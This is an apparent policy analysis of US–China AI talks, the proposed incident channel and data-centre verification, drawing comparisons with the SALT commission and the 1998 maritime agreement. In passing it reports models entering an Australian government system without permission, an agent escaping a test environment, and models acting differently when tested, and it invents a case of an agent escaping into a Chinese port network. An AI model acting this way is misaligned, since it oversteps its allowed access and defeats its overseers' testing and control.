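In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally taken this position together. They did not specify how much AI could be used in the work leading up to such a decision.

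Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls the statement a clear red line. But Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, and suggests that the two sides go through the steps of deployment and decision-making to identify specific risks. If Sun is right, they still have to decide which uses of AI to rule out. They would also have trouble verifying compliance, because satellite images can't show whether a human or an AI makes a decision inside a command system.

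After Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration was lukewarm about safety talks and dealt with China mostly over chips and computing power. That began to change when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep non-state actors from getting the most powerful models (Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that it was "a little hard" to agree on them while the two countries were competing.

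On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House had not yet announced such a dialogue.

Bessent said Beijing was interested in talks because the United States was ahead. The US lead may have been enough to bring China into talks, but it would not necessarily help the two sides agree on limits. Graybeal suspected that the Soviets rejected a missile freeze in 1964 partly because they were behind.

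### The agreement of September 2026

Trade officials held the next talks on AI. On 20 September Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Bessent presented this as a means of communication, far short of a treaty. Greer said that export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the talks.

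The Americans had reportedly also planned to raise cyberattacks that use AI and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Li confirmed only that the talks had covered AI. The next day Beijing had still not said whether it accepted the alert system.

On 24 September China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The two countries had already held talks on AI in Geneva, but diplomats led those.

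Xi was in Washington on a state visit that week, and afterwards the two governments announced both the dialogue and the AI incident channel. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements together. Both describe a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents, but there are two differences:

| | White House | Chinese government |
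|---|---|---|
| Subject of the dialogue and channel | "Super intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese government kept the usual name in its statement. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident with an ordinary model could use the American wording, though not the Chinese, to argue that the channel did not cover it. The difference may never matter, since Trump uses the new term for AI in general.

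The two governments also said their militaries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the memorandum separately from the AI channel and says the militaries should sign it as soon as possible. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told Wu that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to keep the relationship stable for longer.

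Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, supported the dialogue but wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A private body with two members would not be global governance, so his objection does not rule out something like the commission. A body whose decisions bound American companies would be harder to reconcile with his objection.

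### Who answers, and to what

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan on 10 November, in a New York speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control of the technology. They would also set up a direct channel for promptly alerting each other to serious incidents involving their own models (Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026)). He warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

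China's public summary of the September agreement did not mention testing or human judgment. A week after the speech, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident, or what a government should do after receiving an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

Bessent's descriptions imply two thresholds for an alert. In September he proposed alerts about national security events, but in November he spoke of serious incidents involving the alerting country's models, which could include a laboratory accident that threatened neither country's security. The November version also assumes that the country whose model is involved will know about the incident first. If criminals used a Chinese model to attack an American hospital, the Americans would probably notice before the Chinese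 government did.

A recent case shows how hard either threshold can be to apply. OpenAI said that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. The company reported no evidence that individual records had been accessed. The incident might well count as serious under Bessent's November wording, because an American model entered a foreign government's system without permission. But it is hard to see it as a national security event for the United States or China. The US government also could not have reported the incident until OpenAI had noticed it and told the government.

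Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear accidents, and by 1976 they had agreed on messages to use in such emergencies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the US and China could start by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, though distrust might hinder even that.

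It is also unclear whether the November round took place. By 17 November the governments had not announced a separate date for it. Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen two days later would advance the dialogue, and AI did come up there. Either government could count that meeting as the promised exchange. But the presidents met for only an hour and had trade, Iran and much else to discuss, so they are very unlikely to have worked out procedures for alerts. The SALT commission had to meet at least twice a year, so a missed session was easy to identify. The September statements promised only one further exchange and did not define what would count as one.

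### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. They agreed to draw up an action plan for what the Chinese call a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026)). In public, Trump opposed global AI regulation, warning that it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on AI safety and for keeping the technology under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

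The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also reached an understanding about military AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, quotes him as saying first that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". He later repeated the second, narrower version.

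The two versions differ greatly. A ship's defensive gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles makes a military decision, but few people would call shooting down one missile a major military action. The first version might therefore ban the gun's automatic mode, while the second almost certainly would not. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean that an officer approves each strike or only that an officer switched the system on.

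Both versions go well beyond the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. Sun had recommended extending that principle to other strategic weapons, but thought the definition and scope needed further discussion, perhaps starting with unofficial talks between experts. The presidents apparently moved faster than he had suggested. But Bessent was giving one government's description in a television interview. Xi's call for human control is consistent with that description but much more general. As with the American definition of a heavy missile in 1972, Bessent's account will not bind the other side unless Beijing has accepted, or later accepts, the same words.

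### Trade officials and the chip controls

The Treasury and the trade negotiators have taken over a subject that the National Security Council and State Department handled in 2024. This has some advantages. Bessent has direct access to Trump, and He Lifeng is a vice premier, so questions can reach both countries' leaders quickly, as Graybeal and Buchheim thought they should. Economic officials can also offer concessions that the SALT Commissioners could not, such as tariff cuts.

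But the AI talks could get caught up in trade disputes. The two countries' tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December, with the tariff cuts still unfinished. If the truce collapses, the same officials will be handling AI alerts and fighting over tariffs. The officials named at the September talks were also economic specialists, whereas the SALT commission had military and intelligence advisers who could judge whether an explanation was technically plausible.

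The Americans tried to keep the two subjects apart by leaving chip controls out of the September talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The presidents still met and, by Bessent's account, agreed on human involvement in military decisions. This is some evidence that the separation can work, and it is in line with Graybeal's advice not to make one question depend on another.

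China has less reason to like this arrangement. It has most consistently wanted to reopen chip controls, and it raised them in Geneva in 2024. Like the Soviets in the SALT commission, the Chinese may eventually ask for equal time for their own complaints. An AI dialogue that covered dangerous Chinese models but not American chip policy would look one-sided to them. Washington has no settled position on chips. Bessent acknowledged differences between the Treasury and the Commerce Department over the restrictions, though he played them down and said everyone was committed to following Trump's instructions.

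### The maritime agreement of 1998

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement has lasted long enough to show how the United States and China behave in a standing body. US Defense Secretary William Cohen and Chinese Defense Minister Chi Haotian signed it in Beijing in January 1998. It provides for annual meetings, working groups, and special meetings when both sides want them. The officers who attend discuss topics such as search and rescue, communication between ships, and how to apply the international rules for avoiding collisions.

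The agreement created no rules of its own for ships and aircraft, so the American and Chinese officers had a forum but no agreed standard for judging anyone's conduct. By contrast, the US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, signed the day before the ABM Treaty, banned practices such as simulated attacks on the other side's ships.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged American aircraft landed on the Chinese island of Hainan, where China held its crew of 24 for eleven days until diplomats negotiated their release. A special session under the maritime agreement did not meet until September, after the crew and aircraft had returned to the United States.

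The officers could not have settled the underlying dispute in any case. The United States maintains that international law allows it to carry out surveillance anywhere outside another country's territorial sea, which extends 12 nautical miles from the coast. China objects to such missions in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles. Officers discussing how to avoid collisions can't decide whether the American aircraft should be there at all, and the SALT commission had the same difficulty with the SS-19.

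The two militaries made more progress on procedures. In November 2014 they agreed on rules of behaviour for encounters between ships, and in September 2015 they added rules for aircraft. The rules are not legally binding and mostly restate international practice, but they gave officers an agreed text to compare with actual encounters at later meetings.

It is hard to tell whether this made the sea and air safer. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, despite the rules. China had suspended the maritime talks for more than half of that period, so the count may reflect the state of relations more than any weakness in the rules.

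### Suspensions and critics

China has stopped the talks mainly over Taiwan. In January 2010 it suspended military contacts because of an American arms sale to the island, and the maritime officers did not meet again until October. In August 2022 it cancelled the talks after Nancy Pelosi, the US House speaker, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024, after Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts, and the two sides were still meeting in late 2025.

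In December 2020 the Chinese did not turn up for a scheduled online meeting. Admiral Philip Davidson, who headed the US Indo-Pacific Command, called this another example of China failing to honour its agreements. The Chinese navy replied that the Americans had tried to impose their own agenda.

The main American criticism is that the talks are least likely to take place when the two militaries most need them. China objects that American surveillance causes the danger, and that rules for safe encounters only make the surveillance easier to continue. Both criticisms have some force. The suspensions are documented, and a government that wants foreign aircraft to stay away has little reason to make their flights safer.

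Godek and Elmgren are more positive in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, which uses the maritime agreement as a model for a standing AI dialogue. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain such a body if it meets regularly, keeps to a narrow subject, and offers both sides some practical or strategic value. The maritime talks have resumed after every break for more than a quarter of a century, which supports their argument. But the talks already had a narrow subject and were supposed to be regular when China suspended them, so those two conditions were not enough. China apparently saw more value, for a time, in showing its anger over Taiwan than in continuing the talks.

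### The two bodies compared

| | SALT commission | Maritime agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article XIII of the ABM Treaty and a memorandum between governments | Agreement between the two defence ministries |
| Subject | Carrying out arms agreements and checking compliance | Safety of ships and aircraft that meet at sea |
| Frequency | At least twice a year | Once a year, plus working groups |
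| Level | Commissioners with instructions approved by the national leadership | Military officers, usually led by an admiral or general at the annual meeting |
| Conduct in a crisis | Kept meeting through the 1980s, with special sessions on request | China suspended it in 2010 and 2022; a special session met five months after the 2001 collision |

The commission's stronger legal basis probably helped keep the Soviets attending, because refusing would have breached a treaty. But this can't be the whole explanation, since Russia stopped attending the regular sessions that New START required. Walking out of the commission would also have put at risk the ABM Treaty's limit on an American missile defence that worried the Soviets. China risks much less when it suspends the maritime talks, because the maritime agreement does not restrict the American surveillance it objects to.

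The AI dialogue is currently closer to the maritime agreement than to the SALT commission. It depends on the two presidents' goodwill, and neither government would lose a valued limit on the other if it stopped attending. AI incidents are also harder for the other country to observe than maritime ones. When two ships nearly collide, both crews see it and can record it, but a model may do something dangerous on a company's own computers without anyone in the other country knowing. The AI incident channel will therefore depend heavily on each government's willingness to disclose incidents in its own industry.

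A direct line can also fail because one side refuses to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Pentagon immediately requested a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. American and Chinese officials could agree beforehand to answer AI alerts during any other dispute, including one over Taiwan, but they have not announced such a commitment.

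## What a US–China AI commission would do

The SALT commission oversaw agreements that the two governments had already signed, and many of the limits in them were numbers that satellites could check. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (the ABM Treaty, 1972), for example, allowed a defended missile field only eighteen small radars besides its two large ones. The United States and China have no such numerical limits for AI. Their presidents ended the September summit without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), and the dialogue and incident channel they announced do not restrict anything.

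A commission set up now would therefore have no compliance questions to discuss. It could still do the parts of the SALT commission's job that did not depend on arms limits, such as asking about strange events, exchanging information and drawing up procedures.

### Article XIII without a treaty

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty gave the SALT commission seven functions. Each has some counterpart for AI, but most would be incomplete without a binding limit.

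| Function in Article XIII | What an AI commission could do now | What would need a binding limit |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Compliance and ambiguous situations | Ask about AI incidents and unexplained activity | Raise a possible violation |
| (b) Voluntary information | Share incident reports and testing methods | Check declarations of chips or data centres |
| (c) Unintended interference with national technical means | Report an AI agent that disrupts a satellite system | Enforce a ban on hiding data centres |
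| (d) Changes in the strategic situation | Discuss new AI capabilities | Decide whether a limit still makes sense |
| (e) Dismantling procedures | Write procedures for sending and answering alerts | Write procedures for shutting down chips |
| (f) Improvements and amendments | Revise the alert procedures after using them | Amend the limit |
| (g) Further limits | Discuss what the two sides could limit | Tighten a limit already in force |

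The wording in (a) about ambiguous situations would be the most useful now, because it would let a Commissioner ask about an event without accusing anyone. With AI, it would often be unclear what had happened, and whether it was an accident, a crime or an attack.

The two sides would first have to agree on which events to raise. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents as events that did or could have caused harm to people, property or the environment. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh) uses a much narrower definition, under which an AI system has to endanger life or property in a way that requires an urgent, large-scale response. An OpenAI model's entry into an Australian government service in June 2026 could count under the broad definition but almost certainly not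 under the narrow one. A commission could use the narrow definition for urgent alerts and the broad one to choose subjects for its regular sessions.

The United States and China have some common ground for shared definitions. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents. It found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on the need to tell users how an AI system works. But the documents were collected in April 2024, and the US government has since rescinded one of the most important American ones, an executive order. Two governments can also worry about the same risk and still disagree on when an event is serious enough to report.

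The voluntary wording of (b) fits AI well. At a Brookings Institution event in October, Kyle Chan said the limited sharing he favours could draw on information already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that experts compare ways of testing models that may behave differently when they recognise a test (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). Neither idea requires a government to hand over a model. The drawback, as in 1972, is that a government can stay silent without breaking any rule.

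Under (c), a commission could discuss an AI agent that entered a satellite ground station's computers without being instructed to. Both governments would want to know quickly that nobody had meant to interfere with the satellites. The ABM Treaty also banned deliberate concealment from satellites, but a similar ban for data centres would make little sense until the two sides had agreed on something that satellites could check.

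An example for (d) is the American company Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls this the turning point in the effort to restart US–China talks. A commission could have discussed what such models meant for power grids and hospitals in both countries, although the Americans would probably have said little beyond what Anthropic had published.

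The dismantling procedures in (e) have no AI counterpart until one side agrees to shut something down. Procedures for alerts can come first, and could specify who sends a message, which facts it must contain and how soon the other side must acknowledge it. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, gives the example of an autonomous US military system that malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The US military might need to explain this to the Chinese military within minutes.

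Item (f) would let the commission correct these procedures after the first real alert. Item (g) would let either side propose a limit. The Soviets and Americans hardly used it, and the Chinese and Americans might not either, but it would give them a place to raise proposals. Military AI is one possible subject. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends considering an official dialogue on it that builds on the two countries' 2024 statement about nuclear weapons.

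### The current proposals

Several researchers have published plans for the US–China talks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has the most detailed design for a standing body. In the summary of their plan, Godek and Elmgren list four functions for an AI Risk and Incident Dialogue:

- develop shared definitions of risks and incidents;
- share information routinely;
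- set up procedures for notifying each other of incidents;
- consult after an incident and review it.

These match items (a), (b) and (e) of Article XIII quite closely, although the plan follows the maritime agreement. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Existing military channels would handle AI problems between the two armed forces in the physical world.

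In a paper with Koh, Elmgren explains that IAPS wants a new channel because the existing ones lack AI experts and can be slow. The two defence ministries need 48 hours' notice to set up a call on their telephone link. China left calls on the leaders' hotline unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the collision near Hainan in 2001. Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run the new channel, because governments may be quicker to cut military contacts in a dispute. They also want the two sides to exchange routine messages between emergencies, so that the officials at each end know the procedure and each other.

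The proposed channel would carry only technical facts and exclude discussion of blame, which should make it easier to send a warning. But a government that finds a foreign AI agent in its power grid will first want to know whether someone sent it there. Article XIII's wording on ambiguous situations offers a middle course.

MacCarthy and Schonander propose something more modest, a regular exchange of methods for testing models and reducing risks, without trading concessions. They would leave out chip controls, Chinese access to American models, and any pressure on China to restrict its open models, which anyone can download and modify. "Red lines" could come later, once there was more trust. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, also thinks arms control is the wrong framework for now. At the October event he said the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations.

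This approach avoids the problem of verification because each country would take precautions for its own reasons. But neither country would risk losing a limit it valued by walking out, as the Soviets would have if they had left the Standing Consultative Commission. Learning useful testing methods would still give Chinese officials a reason to attend, but probably a weaker one.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* asks which agencies could speak for each country. It describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the officials who understand advanced models mostly lack the power to make decisions about them, and the powerful agencies mostly lack the knowledge. The US government's main team for testing models, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), cannot stop a company from releasing one. In April 2026 the White House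 pushed out CAISI's new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the center to pause publishing its test reports.

China has a similar gap. The Foreign Ministry can discuss principles, but it lacks the technical staff and the rank to direct the ministries that oversee AI. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI services, has more power at home. China's nearest equivalent to CAISI is a network of institutes. Several of its members test models, but the network itself does not. According to the paper, the two governments would probably need at least a year or two to build a workable arrangement.

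Both papers attribute the failure of the 2024 Geneva talks partly to the choice of delegates, but they disagree about who the delegates were. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political officials. Asia Society says that generalists ran the channel without the necessary technical expertise. In either case, the SALT commission's arrangement was better, because a presidential appointee worked with expert advisers. An AI Commissioner would need people from CAISI and the Energy Department, whose nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024.

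The Chinese proposal closest to these plans comes from Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) suggests starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could develop into a fuller crisis mechanism. Xiao also proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly. Xiao criticises Washington for seeking talks while expanding sanctions and export controls, and Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda of its own.

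Xiao also proposes voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI, and a list of protected types of infrastructure. Though not binding, these lists would give a commission an agreed text to compare with events. The maritime talks had no such text until 2014. It is harder to tell how much of this the Chinese government wants.

Neither the published summary of Godek and Elmgren's proposal nor the other proposals mention the SALT commission. Elmgren and Koh instead cite the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a US–Russian system for exchanging notifications, and the Asia Society compares AI with the early nuclear age only in general terms. This is understandable because the commission's main job was implementing treaties, and nobody expects an AI treaty soon. But the commission also had rules, tested in practice, for asking about an event that neither side could yet explain,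 and the published plans barely address such inquiries.

### What satellites can see

A data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, China, illustrates how much outsiders can learn. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in the research group's directory of AI data centres, estimated in November 2026 that the site had as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Its computers could draw about 170 megawatts.

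Analysts reached these figures by estimating how much power the cooling equipment visible in satellite images could support, then combining that estimate with company disclosures and what they knew about Huawei's chips. To find out whether a building was in use, they looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for the coloured smudges that spinning fans leave in the images. In March 2026 one building had cooling towers but no vapour, and a crane stood over it, so they did not count it as fully operational. By 12 May the fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

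This is a lot to learn about a foreign site without entering it. But the chip estimate depends partly on what Chinese companies and officials publish, and they could stop. The power of Soviet radars was similarly hard to judge.

The images show much less about what the computers do. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) cites company documents suggesting that a large part of the campus specialises in AI, with servers meant mainly for training and running large models. The site probably has many users. The fans turn in the same way whether the chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Someone can also copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to another site without changing how either building looks.

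### What research on verification has found

To verify an AI agreement, governments would need to confirm that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules and that there are no undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks for these two tasks. Three rely on people instead of equipment: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and each country's own intelligence.

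Hidden sites are likely to be the weak point. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Data centres that use Huawei's chips are easier to find because the chips need more power for the same amount of computing. At Horinger's ratio, a 10-megawatt site using Huawei's chips would match fewer than 5,000 H100s.

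Epoch AI searched public sources for large sites only and located about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It traced 15.7 million of the chips to specific companies. Governments could find more with their own satellites and intelligence agents, but at least hundreds of thousands of chips have no known owner.

A limit will be harder to verify if developers need fewer chips to build a dangerous model, because it would then have to cover smaller sites, which look more like ordinary buildings. SALT's launcher limits had a comparable weakness, since designers could put more warheads on each missile, but that did not make silos smaller or harder to spot.

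*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could evade an agreement by putting its computers on the seabed, and whether heat, sound or images would reveal them. It starts from the premise that nobody has established whether underwater sites could be big enough to train the most advanced models.

Checking a known site is easier if its owner lets inspectors in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as possible with current methods, but they are labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a stricter system with cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of the work a company says it did. If doubts remained, the operator could switch off the chips.

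They consider this technically sufficient, but they leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. Those would probably take up most of a commission's time.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) identifies a deeper difficulty, which is that no instrument for AI models is equivalent to the neutron detectors used under the INF Treaty. Inspectors could tell types of missile apart by measuring neutrons, and experts on both sides could agree on what the reading meant. Researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet produce evidence of danger that experts everywhere would accept. An agreement on the number of chips at a site would therefore be much easier to check than one on what a model can do.

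### What the companies know

Each government in the SALT commission owned the missiles and radars it had to explain, whereas companies hold most of the facts about AI. Washington has limited means of getting those facts, because CAISI's testing agreements are voluntary and a June 2026 executive order only encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to their most capable models. Chinese regulators require security assessments from developers but may not learn of every accident.

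An American Commissioner could not promise prompt answers unless companies had to report serious incidents to the US government. Company engineers would also need to join the advisers, and their employers might not want a competitor or a foreign government to hear the details.

### An invented case: an agent in a Chinese port

Both of the following cases are invented. They follow the SALT commission's 1973 Regulations and the Commissioners' right to call extra sessions.

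An AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks on computers by itself, could escape from an American company's test environment and enter the network of a Chinese port. This is plausible because, according to Xiao, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into a computer environment at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a Chinese open model helped contain it.

Between sessions, the Chinese Commissioner sends a message asking whether the Americans know about the program, whether it is still running and how to stop it. The American Commissioner could acknowledge the message within hours and promise to investigate. The exchange could then stall because the company has not noticed the escape. To find the right agent, the Americans would need records from the port's network, but Beijing might hold them back to avoid revealing how it detects intruders.

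Suppose the company finds the agent and stops it, and the Chinese then ask whether the intrusion was an accident. The Americans could give the test's start and end times, name the company and say that no government agency was involved. China could not verify the denial, because Washington would say the same about a real spying operation. But the port's engineers could confirm that the intrusion had stopped.

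*Extra session with experts.* Either Commissioner could call an extra session and bring in engineers. The Chinese would ask what the agent had read or changed and whether it had left anything behind. The company could supply a list of the agent's actions for them to check against their own records. Sharing that list would be harder if the agent had got in through a software flaw that American intelligence was also using. The Chinese might also ask to test the model. The Americans would almost certainly refuse, because giving China access to the latest models is "politically radioactive" in Washington, according to the analyst Paul Triolo (quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander).

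The two sides could set up a working group to write a procedure under which laboratories keep an emergency contact on duty and report an escaped AI agent within a fixed time. The Commissioners could then record the procedure in English and Chinese. The hardest question would be whether it covered agents that intelligence services use. Both governments would be unlikely to accept such coverage, so the procedure would probably apply only to accidents at companies.

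The commission could keep its discussions private, but the port, the company or outside researchers might make the incident public first. Even so, the two sides would have a good chance of settling a case like this if it really was an accident. A country gives up little by stopping a test, just as the Soviets gave up little by switching off an SA-5 radar.

### An invented case: a data centre nobody has announced

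Suppose American satellites find a new complex in western China with enough cooling for 150 megawatts of computers, and no company or local government has said what it is for.

| Step | What the Americans ask | What China could offer | Where it would stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before a regular session | Who runs the site, and for what purpose? | The operator's name and a general purpose | China has no duty to declare the site |
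| Session with experts | How many chips does it have, and who uses them? | A rough total and the main customers | The answer could help the Americans enforce export controls |
| Working group | Can American inspectors visit? | A tour of the building | A tour would not reveal what the chips compute, and China would want a visit in return |
| Written record | Will China report a change of use? | A promise to do so | Satellites could not confirm that China was keeping the promise |

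Today the question would probably fail at the first step, because it would not be tied to an agreement, as Buchheim thought every question should be. The Chinese could respond by asking about an American data centre, and either side could decline to answer without breaking a rule.

If the two countries had agreed to declare every data centre above 10 megawatts, China would have to either explain the site or leave a possible violation unanswered. The Americans could compare any explanation with the power lines, cooling equipment and construction at the site.

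A truthful explanation would still be less reassuring than it was for the III-X silos. Turning a silo into a launcher would have taken months, but a data centre's operator can change its use by loading different software. An agreement would be easier to check if it limited the total number of chips or required some of them to stay off, whatever their intended use. Outsiders could at least partly check whether a large site had shut down completely from its fans and cooling towers, which Epoch AI used to judge which buildings at Horinger were running.

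### Spying, delay and speed

Both sides could use a commission to gather intelligence. Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, has recommended AI talks partly for this reason. At an event in July, she said they would give the United States "visibility" into China's progress, and she asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them (Chow, 2026, in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials who read that would have good reason to say less in the talks. Americans likewise suspect that Chinese researchers who want access to advanced models to assess their safety may be gathering intelligence.

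In the SALT commission, the United States and the Soviet Union managed the risk of spying by withholding information, which made some of their answers less useful. The chance to learn something may also have kept both sides interested in attending, so the risk is more a reason to choose the agenda carefully than a reason not to meet.

Delay is a more serious objection. The Soviets kept building the Krasnoyarsk radar for four years while the Commissioners argued about it. A government that had trained a dangerous model could likewise promise to investigate, ask for more details and wait for the next session. Talks can also turn into a "ritual airing of grievances", a phrase from Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, written after an earlier summit in 2023.

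It would help to set a deadline for first answers to a government's questions and to let either government act on its own while talks continued, though neither rule would force an honest reply. But it is not clear that the Soviets would have stopped building the Krasnoyarsk radar any sooner without the SALT commission, and its meetings did not prevent Washington from complaining in public or raising the matter with Soviet leaders.

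In *AI Dialogue with China*, the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, supports talks and crisis channels but warns that they could drift into binding limits that only the United States would honour. It cites Japan, which left the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s after its rivals had planned their fleets around them, and the Soviet Union, which secretly built a huge biological weapons programme after signing a ban. It also argues that AI has no equivalent of a warship's tonnage, which the naval treaties limited.

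The objection is too strong, since outsiders can count some chips and estimate a large site's power. But it is right about what those chips produce, because a country could stay within a limit on computing and still train a more capable model than its rival. The objection is therefore a strong argument against a treaty on what models can do, but a much weaker one against a commission that handles alerts and has no limits to enforce.

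The last objection is that AI moves too fast for a body like this. According to the CIA's chronology, the SALT commission did not meet in session between 16 November 1973 and 2 April 1974. Epoch AI estimates that computing power at the Horinger site grew from the equivalent of 19,000 H100s in March 2026 to 81,000 in August. A question raised about the site at a spring session would have been out of date by autumn.

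Regular sessions would be too slow for emergencies, but the SALT Commissioners could also send messages and hold extra sessions. The protocol that the Standing Consultative Commission (1973) signed at its first official meeting also allowed them to amend their own Regulations without a new treaty. An AI commission could leave urgent warnings to the incident channel and use its sessions for slower work, such as definitions and reviews of past incidents.

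The approval process at home, which kept Graybeal waiting in Geneva in 1974, would be harder to speed up. If an AI agent were spreading through another country's hospitals, officials would need advance permission to share the basic facts without waiting for their leaders. Elmgren and Koh favour the Cyberspace Administration on the Chinese side partly because it could get a warning to technical staff without first sending it to political leaders.
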